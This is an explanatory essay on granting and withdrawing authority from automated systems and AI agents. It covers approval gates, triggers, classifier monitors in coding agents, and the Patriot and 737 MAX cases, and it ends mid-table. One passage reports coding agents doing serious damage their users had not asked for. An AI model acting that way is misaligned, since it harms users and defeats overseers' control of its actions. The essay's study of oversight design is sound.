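# What automation rollbacks teach about giving AI agents more authority

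## What is delegated authority, and what counts as a rollback?

Delegated authority is the set of actions a machine may take without a person approving each one, within any limits on size, place and time. Organisations have delegated authority to missile batteries, flight software, trading programs, driverless cars and trains, and have often taken some of it back after a failure. A rollback is a deliberate reduction in delegated authority, from a tighter limit to complete withdrawal. Organisations now face the same decisions with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting through software or machines, not only by answering questions.

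Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. At first the agent reads each complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund. An employee approves or corrects the draft before any money moves. After some months of good drafts, the shop lets the agent issue small refunds alone, and later large ones. The agent's authority has grown, though its software may not have changed. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also advises handing large refunds to a person, at least early in a deployment, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

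### The terms of a delegation

A full description of the refund agent's authority has to cover what the agent may do, how large an action may be, how far someone can undo the action, and what part a person plays.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes sorting kinds of action into three tiers: those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. In the paper's worked example, an agent prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists without being asked, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may not sign the discharge order or send the instructions to the patient.

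An agent's authority needs a limit on the size of each action and a limit on the total. A cap on each refund does little if the agent misreads one rule and pays ten thousand small refunds overnight. Running copies of the agent makes this worse because they tend to have the same flaw. This can lead to a shared failure, in which a single fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at about the same time.

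Whether anyone can undo an action depends heavily on the setting. A programmer can reverse a coding agent's change to a version-controlled repository in a minute, but no one can reverse an agent's control commands to a chemical plant that easily. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil companies, make this comparison in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Refunds fall somewhere in between, because the shop can ask for its money back but may not get it. When granting permissions, the software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

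A person can oversee a machine in several ways. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. In the loosest arrangement, a person only audits the records after the money has been sent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

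None of this measures how good the agent is. Zheng and colleagues keep two separate scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what its owner allows. The scale of permission has five steps:

- the agent runs one bounded task when a person calls it;
- it advises, and people carry out the advice;
- it acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other mitigation to limit the harm;
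- it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps;
- it runs operations under policies that people set beforehand.

An agent's capability sets the highest level of authority it can be given, and the organisation then permits that level or a lower one, depending on risk, reversibility and who will answer for the result. In the same way, an employee who could do a job alone may still need a signature. Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to a data-engineering agent already in use at their company, which they rated high on capability but deliberately held to a lower permission level. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three levels. Because permission is separate from capability, an owner can lower an agent's authority in an afternoon without changing the software, and raise it again the same way.

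### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading machine authority decades before AI agents existed. The scale most of them cite goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form in which it became standard. In paraphrase:

1. The machine gives no help. The person decides and acts.
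2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

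Level 5 is the highest level with a human in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest example of a human on the loop. The refund agent starts at level 5 and goes straight to level 7 or 8 for small refunds.

More usefully, Parasuraman and colleagues object to treating automation as one quantity. They divide a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The refund agent reads the complaint and the order history, estimates whether the claim is genuine, chooses an amount, and pays. In the drafting stage, the reading and estimating are already fully automatic, and only the payment waits for a person. The paper's main test for a design is how it affects the people involved, such as their workload and their grasp of the situation. The machine's reliability and the consequences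 of a wrong action are secondary tests.

Current coding agents show the same unevenness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each instruction from a person led the agent to take around ten actions.

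Which rollback will work also depends on which function failed. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes because the order database gives it stale records. Restoring employee approval at the payment step would achieve little, because the employee would see the same stale records. The remedy has to address how the information is acquired.

The ten levels leave out the size and reversibility of an agent's actions. For a shop owner's purposes, a level 8 agent that can refund at most the price of a coffee has less authority than a level 6 agent with no refund limit.

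### Forms of rollback, gates and triggers

Rollbacks come in six common forms, and most of them change one term of the delegation while leaving the rest alone.

| Form | What changes | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mode ban | One way of operating becomes unavailable | The shop switches off overnight batch processing |
| Size cap | Each action, or the total, gets a lower limit | Only small refunds go out unapproved |
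| Narrower operating conditions | The machine works on fewer tasks, in fewer places or with fewer kinds of input | Domestic orders only |
| Restored approval | A person must again say yes first | The agent goes back to drafting |
| Suspension | The machine stops, with a return in view | No refunds from the agent until an inquiry ends |
| Withdrawal | The machine stops for good | Employees take the work back |

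Here, "operating conditions" means the tasks, surroundings and inputs for which someone has tested and approved the system. Forms of rollback often combine, and a suspended system frequently returns under a cap.

Some events look like rollbacks but are not. An outage reduces what a machine does, but nobody decided on it. A software repair that leaves permissions unchanged affects the machine's capability, not its authority. A user who interrupts an agent mid-task is using a veto they already had. The user rolls back the agent's authority by changing the settings so that it must ask next time.

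An agent's authority should increase only after it passes a gate, which is a stated condition along with the evidence needed to show that the condition has been met. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent perform a type of action without approval once people have been approving roughly 95% of its proposals for that type unchanged. Irreversible actions always need approval under this scheme. Setting a separate gate for each type of action is sensible, because an agent that handles address changes well may still handle refunds badly. But the 95% threshold comes from a single practitioner's article and isn't based on measurement.

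Arora and colleagues place a gate earlier, at the decision whether to use an agent at all. For example, a hospital might require the discharge agent to cut delays by at least 20% compared with the existing process over 90 patient episodes. The team has to write this threshold down before building anything, because if they chose it after seeing the results, they could pick one that justified any outcome.

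A trigger, by contrast, is a stated event or measurement that causes authority to be reduced. One of the discharge agent's triggers is chart data that stays missing for two hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trigger in daily use. In auto mode, a second program, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. If the agent cannot make progress, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action. This is restored approval, applied to one session within seconds and without an inquiry. Manual approval is also the fallback state here, meaning what the system and its operators do once authority has been withdrawn. A fallback state needs someone able to take over, which a shop lacks if it has dismissed its refund clerks.

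### How much agents do unsupervised

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked unapproved changes to systems. Six months later, Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that only 49% could audit every action. These findings can both be true because an organisation counts towards the 70% if it lets even one agent take one action alone, though most of its staff may still approve nearly everything.

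Enthusiasm for delegating authority also fluctuates. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported two monthly surveys of firms that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. This drop is weak evidence of widespread rollbacks, because the figure combines practice with plans and such a large change in one month may partly reflect who answered.

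Logs are better evidence than polls, though they come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and it did not have access to any review that took place outside the logs.

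The same study followed people as they gained experience with Claude Code. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop without anyone setting conditions for the change.

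By the summer, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the checks. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. Many users of a leading coding agent would now have to switch on approval of each action, which was the starting point of the refund example.

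Some users also delegate more work in a day than they could approve step by step. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users of the company's agent Codex had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The heaviest 1% of users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents in parallel.

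### The selection problem

Most of what we know about giving machines authority comes from accidents. After a crash or a trading loss, investigators collect logs, interview operators and publish long reports. They rarely do this when an organisation gives a machine more authority and nothing goes wrong. The cases available for study are therefore skewed towards failures, which limits what we can conclude from them.

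A made-up example shows how far accident reports can mislead. Suppose 1,000 organisations give a machine more authority, and 808 of them do so without testing the change beforehand. Eight of those 808 have a serious accident, as do two of the 192 that ran the test, so the accident rate is about 1% in each group. On these numbers the test made no difference. But even a careful reader of the ten accident reports could not discover that, and might blame the missing test because eight of the ten organisations had skipped it. The reports leave out the 990 organisations that had no accident, 800 of which had also skipped the test.

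Missing reports can also make automation look safer than it is. A near miss is an error that could have caused serious harm but did not, and outside industries with compulsory reporting it often leaves no trace. A quiet rollback, in which a manager restores the approval step after a bad week and tells no one, often leaves none either. A clean record, meaning a period or number of uses without a failure of the kind being counted, can therefore hide many unreported problems.

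Agent logs only partly fill the gap. They show millions of uneventful sessions, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code. The company looked for harm in sessions its safety systems had already flagged. In 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, the agent had done serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for. The study does not give the rate across all sessions, which is presumably far lower.

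Accident reports are still good evidence of how failures happen. A thorough investigation of a single failure can show that a certain fault is possible, how it got past the people meant to catch it, and what happened when the operator cut the machine's authority. To learn how often such faults occur, or whether most expansions of authority go well, we also need to count the cases where nothing went wrong.

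## What happened when the Patriot's automatic mode was restricted?

The Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system, and each Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. After the first loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, but a battery still shot down the second aircraft. The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, so they were of little use against missiles.

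*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the fullest public account. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. He had argued against the automatic mode years earlier, so he is partly describing how he was proved right. Official reports support much of his account but differ on some important points.

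### Two modes and a borrowed logic

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot's computer tracks and ranks targets but does not fire until an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that identification has a separate setting. A crew can therefore let the computer decide what an object is and still keep the decision to fire.

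Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was nearly all-or-nothing. Once it was on, operators had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that his company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission to start, the computer controlled the interceptors. This automation made sense because there would be little in that part of the sky except warheads, and missing one was far worse than wasting an interceptor.

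The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. The Army applied the same logic to it without seriously considering these differences.

### From discouraged to default

When the Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984, mainly as a defence against aircraft, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had found the mode's logic "brittle", meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

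By the 1991 Gulf War, upgrades had given the Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq was firing. Scuds arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The war convinced the Army that the mode worked.

The evidence was thin. The military and Raytheon, the manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors could credit the Patriot with at most four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Even a true 80% success rate would have shown only that the automatic mode could hit missiles. It was still unclear after the war whether that mode would avoid firing on friendly aircraft.

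In 1992 Hawley set out his objections in a working paper and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but he did not persuade them. The Army instead used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Later tests showed the computer misclassifying objects in the air, but Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that neither the software nor the training fully dealt with the problem. By 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn and colleagues report, though the Patriot had not passed any check for being given more authority.

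After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley makes the more modest claim that specialists in his field can foresee the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often. An officer who read the paper in 1992 would have learned that friendly aircraft were at risk, but not whether to expect one loss in a war or one in fifty years.

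### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them.

Several protections had already failed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

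- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. They were so broad that a descending aircraft could match them.
- The Tornado did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. Its equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind of query that all coalition aircraft used.
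- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The ministry says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says they had under ten seconds. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

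The ministry states that the crew launched the missile, so the computer did not fire on its own. Kahn and colleagues also say that a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents. The fault lay in analysing the information. The computer had misclassified the aircraft, and the crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had little to check the classification against. An approval step gives weak protection when the approver has little means of checking the information, as with the refund agent's stale records.

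### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Batteries moved their launchers to standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target and decide to engage it, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, this arrangement failed. Hawley gives the sequence as follows:

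1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready therefore fired.
4. Near its expected target, the interceptor switched to its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was close by. The interceptor hit it and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

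The standby order had put a person back into the process, but at the wrong step. That person gave a routine order to ready the launchers, rather than approving a launch as an operator does in semi-automatic mode, and the automatic logic turned the order into a launch. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

Other accounts of that night differ. Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. But a passage NBC News quotes from the same summary is closer to Hawley's account. In it, the centre ordered a battery "to launch status", two missiles followed, and someone had broken the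 procedures for reaching that status. In a third version, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently.

So it remains unclear whether anyone meant to fire. The standby order gave people more time, but no new information about the track. It failed because the tactical director misunderstood what his own command would do, if Hawley is right, or because the person reviewing the track relied on the same wrong classification, if the naval analysts are.

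The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the engagement after launch, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the board's advice.

The Army later added a dedicated setting for this restriction, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes the setting and calls standby launchers a poor way to prevent automatic engagements. Standby also blocked automatic firing, but under Weapon Safe operators lift the block by deciding to engage a particular target.

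### The Air Force takes the authority to fire

Patriot units operated under Air Force control. After one shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred them from firing at anything, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved.

Crews may have time to ask before firing at an aircraft, but they often don't with a short-range ballistic missile, so the new rule nearly amounted to a suspension. Hawley judged that it effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The batteries launched nothing more during that phase of the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

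Because of that luck, the restriction's drawbacks did not show. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight as hits and the ninth as a probable hit, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. The Board added that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the 1991 Scuds, did not break up in flight.

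The Air Force had therefore given up a defence with a strong recent record to stop an error that had happened twice. Whether this was a good trade depended mostly on how many missiles Iraq would still fire, which nobody could know. The lack of further shootdowns does little to justify the decision, because holding fire would prevent mistaken shootdowns whether or not it was the right choice overall.

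### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Board praised the system but criticized how the Army ran it. Crews operated it largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. Over 30 days, however, they faced nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights, which the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

US Patriot batteries carried out only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. The Patriot looks very accurate if the two aircraft lost are instead counted against all 41,000 flights, a rate of one in 20,500. The share of engagements is so much worse because there were so few real targets.

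If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have accounted for about 0.2% of engagements. With only nine missiles, lowering that share to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, roughly 1/22 of the Patriot's actual rate.

Each flight could also come within view of more than one battery. The coalition had about 60, so if every battery had seen every flight, there would have been roughly 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. At one error per million chances, we would expect two or three aircraft to be shot down. No battery saw every flight, so the true number of chances was lower, but the Board also said that with millions of possible sightings, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

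This arithmetic fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. If Hawley is right about the false track, the computer reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than misreading the F/A-18, and the interceptor then found the aircraft in the crowded sky. A local television station, CBS-11 (2004), reported that batteries registered hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. That number may be unreliable, because the same report says the Tornado appeared as a ballistic missile, which contradicts the British inquiry. If the number is roughly right, nearly all the false tracks passed without a launch, and the Army could have counted them as warnings.

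The Board blamed other failures as well as automation. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". In a third friendly-fire incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it, damaging the radar.

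The Board recommended repairing the identification system, improving the links and giving operators more control. But human control has also failed. The Navy trains the crews of Aegis, a similar system, to make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of one Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues note that Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, and that the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

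### The Patriot's authority today

The Army changed its software, command arrangements and training after 2003, with limited results. Hawley called simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft still "all-too-frequent" in a test of the new software that ended in 2006. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script, and that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

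Newer sources suggest that the limits on automatic mode depend on the type of target, though they do not establish whether the Air Force has returned that authority. Brookings quotes a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Operators may choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and crews typically use automatic. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026), the commander describes a human decision-maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. He was speaking about air defence generally, in answer to a question about another system.

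The Patriot is in combat use again. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* reports that in June 2025, crews defending Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, against Iranian missiles fired the largest Patriot salvo in US history.

The manual's rule gives the machine more authority when there is little time to react and less where friendly aircraft are most likely to be. But the rule depends on the system classifying the target correctly. In 2003 the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the track that led to the F/A-18's loss as a ballistic missile. The manual still allows crews to engage both types of missile automatically.

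## How did the 737 MAX's flight software gain, lose and regain authority?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a passenger jet that entered service in May 2017. Its flight software included a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. In November 2020 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let it fly again with a much more restricted MCAS.

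Patriot crews knew that their computer could fire. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the first crash.

The fullest account of the software's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but they had Boeing's internal emails and test records and quote many of them.

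### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

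FAA certification requires a tight, high-speed turn. During this turn, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, but the rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

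Pilots were on the loop. They could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motors.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS had little authority. It worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that both let MCAS act at those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

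A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The House Committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing did not redo its safety analysis after redesigning MCAS. Its engineers decided that the change did not require a new study of single and multiple failures, and its table of hazards still listed the old limit on MCAS. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed function.

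Boeing denies hiding the change. It says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. Boeing's account is compatible with the panel's finding that information about MCAS reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so that few people could have understood the system as a whole. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated those to Boeing too in the final months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017.

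Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker, with safeguards that the MAX version lacked. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. A pilot could switch it off just by pulling back on the stick.

### One sensor and no limit on the total

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose. MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between flights. The sensors stick out into the airflow, and birds and ground equipment can damage them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

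In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. The following June, a colleague assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately if it received faulty data, but it did not shut down in either crash.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. The FAA (2020), in its summary of the review that returned the MAX to service, explains the cycle:

1. The faulty sensor reports a high angle of attack, and MCAS moves the stabiliser to lower the nose.
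2. The pilot presses a switch on the control column to move the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS resets.
4. Five seconds later, if the sensor still reads high, MCAS moves the stabiliser by the same amount again, whatever position it is now in.

The 2.5-degree cap therefore limited each activation but not the total, like a cap on each refund an AI agent issues with no cap on the sum. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot. Under the original cap of 0.6 degrees, moving the stabiliser that far would have taken eight or nine activations.

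Boeing had also seen signs of this in June 2016, when a test pilot found MCAS working against his adjustments to the stabiliser. An engineer wrote that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but he did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting decided against a redesign, and Boeing judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation.

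### Four seconds or ten

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it counted on the pilots as the backup. It assumed they would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already trained for, and respond correctly within about four seconds. The FAA assumed a similar reaction time in its guidance, but the international panel found no studies to support that assumption.

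Boeing had evidence against the assumption from the start. In simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". In certification, that term means a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure catastrophic, since not every pilot would recognise it quickly enough.

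A catastrophic rating would have required specific safeguards in the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing chose a less severe rating, "major", partly because it accepted the four-second figure. Boeing noted the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing has found no record of showing any of them to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to share them.

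Two pilots are far too few to show how often crews would react slowly, and the sessions simulated a runaway in a steep test turn, not the sequence that led to the crashes. But the accident crews had a harder task in one way, because the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS fault combined with all of these.

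### A procedure instead of a grounding

The Lion Air aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Within days, evidence pointed to a bad angle-of-attack sensor. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself and certain warnings appeared.

The directive left MCAS with all its authority, so it was not a rollback. It only tried to help pilots make better use of a veto they already had. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the name, later explaining that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. It left pilots without an understanding of MCAS, required no training, and gave them a long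 list of symptoms that did not identify the fault. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, following many requests for information.

On 3 December the FAA projected as many as 15 fatal accidents if Boeing never fixed MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. The agency assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly over the life of the programme and that 1% of crews would not carry out the directive successfully.

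Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320. That is a terrible record for a modern airliner, but it does not mean a crash was likely within months. If about 400 aircraft were in service that winter and each would fly for 30 years, a fleet of that size would have one such crash about every 24 years, based on the FAA's numbers. Someone who trusted the estimate could reasonably think it safe to wait a few months for new software.

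The crash estimate depends heavily on the 1% failure rate. If 10% of crews failed, the same fleet would have a crash about every two and a half years. If half failed, as one of the two pilots in Boeing's simulator sessions did, it would have one about every six months. The FAA was choosing among these possibilities without knowing about the sessions.

The FAA defends its decision by saying that it acted immediately on the information it had, and that it issued the directive as an interim measure and then immediately told Boeing to address the software. Its review board considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the new software was ready. Boeing says its own risk analysis supported that conclusion. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said the December analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the agency's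 top safety official, told committee staff that what the FAA learned after the crash had raised no serious red flags for him, because the flight deck's design relied on pilots to intervene.

This defence is fairly strong for early November, when the FAA knew little, but it weakens over the winter. On 17 December, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation showing that the company had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. By February, an FAA office had drafted a review of how the agency certified MCAS. The draft found that Boeing had complied with the rules, but in the House Committee's reading it also implied that the assumptions about pilots' reactions were faulty. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

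The interim measure also lasted longer than expected. On 27 November Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that new software might be ready in about six weeks, but airlines were still flying with the old version fifteen weeks later.

### The evidence for the grounding

On 10 March 2019 the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. According to Aviation Week, its crew flipped the cutout switches for a short time. They then tried to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the stabiliser was so far out of position that the force of the air made the wheel hard to turn. They switched the motors back on to try to raise the nose, which also gave MCAS control of the stabiliser again. The procedure's fallback, moving the stabiliser by hand, was hardest to use in the situation that MCAS had created.

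China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March, and other countries soon followed. The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes had a common cause, which it says arrived as follows:

- On 11 March it received additional satellite tracking data for the flight, which it analysed over the next day and night.
- The tracking data resembled the record from the Lion Air flight recorder.
- On 13 March wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could activate.

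The FAA grounded the MAX that day, the last civil aviation authority to do so. A new risk analysis, completed on 12 March, supported the decision. The evidence established only a possible link between the two crashes, and the regulators that acted first had even less evidence. They acted because a new type of aircraft had crashed twice in under five months in similar circumstances. The FAA required stronger evidence, which delayed its decision by only a couple of days, but it had already let the aircraft fly all winter.

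### The conditions for return

The FAA listed seven problems that Boeing had to fix. Four of them changed the terms of MCAS's authority:

| | At the time of the crashes | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One sensor | Two sensors compared, so one faulty reading should not activate MCAS |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot's correction | Acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to low |
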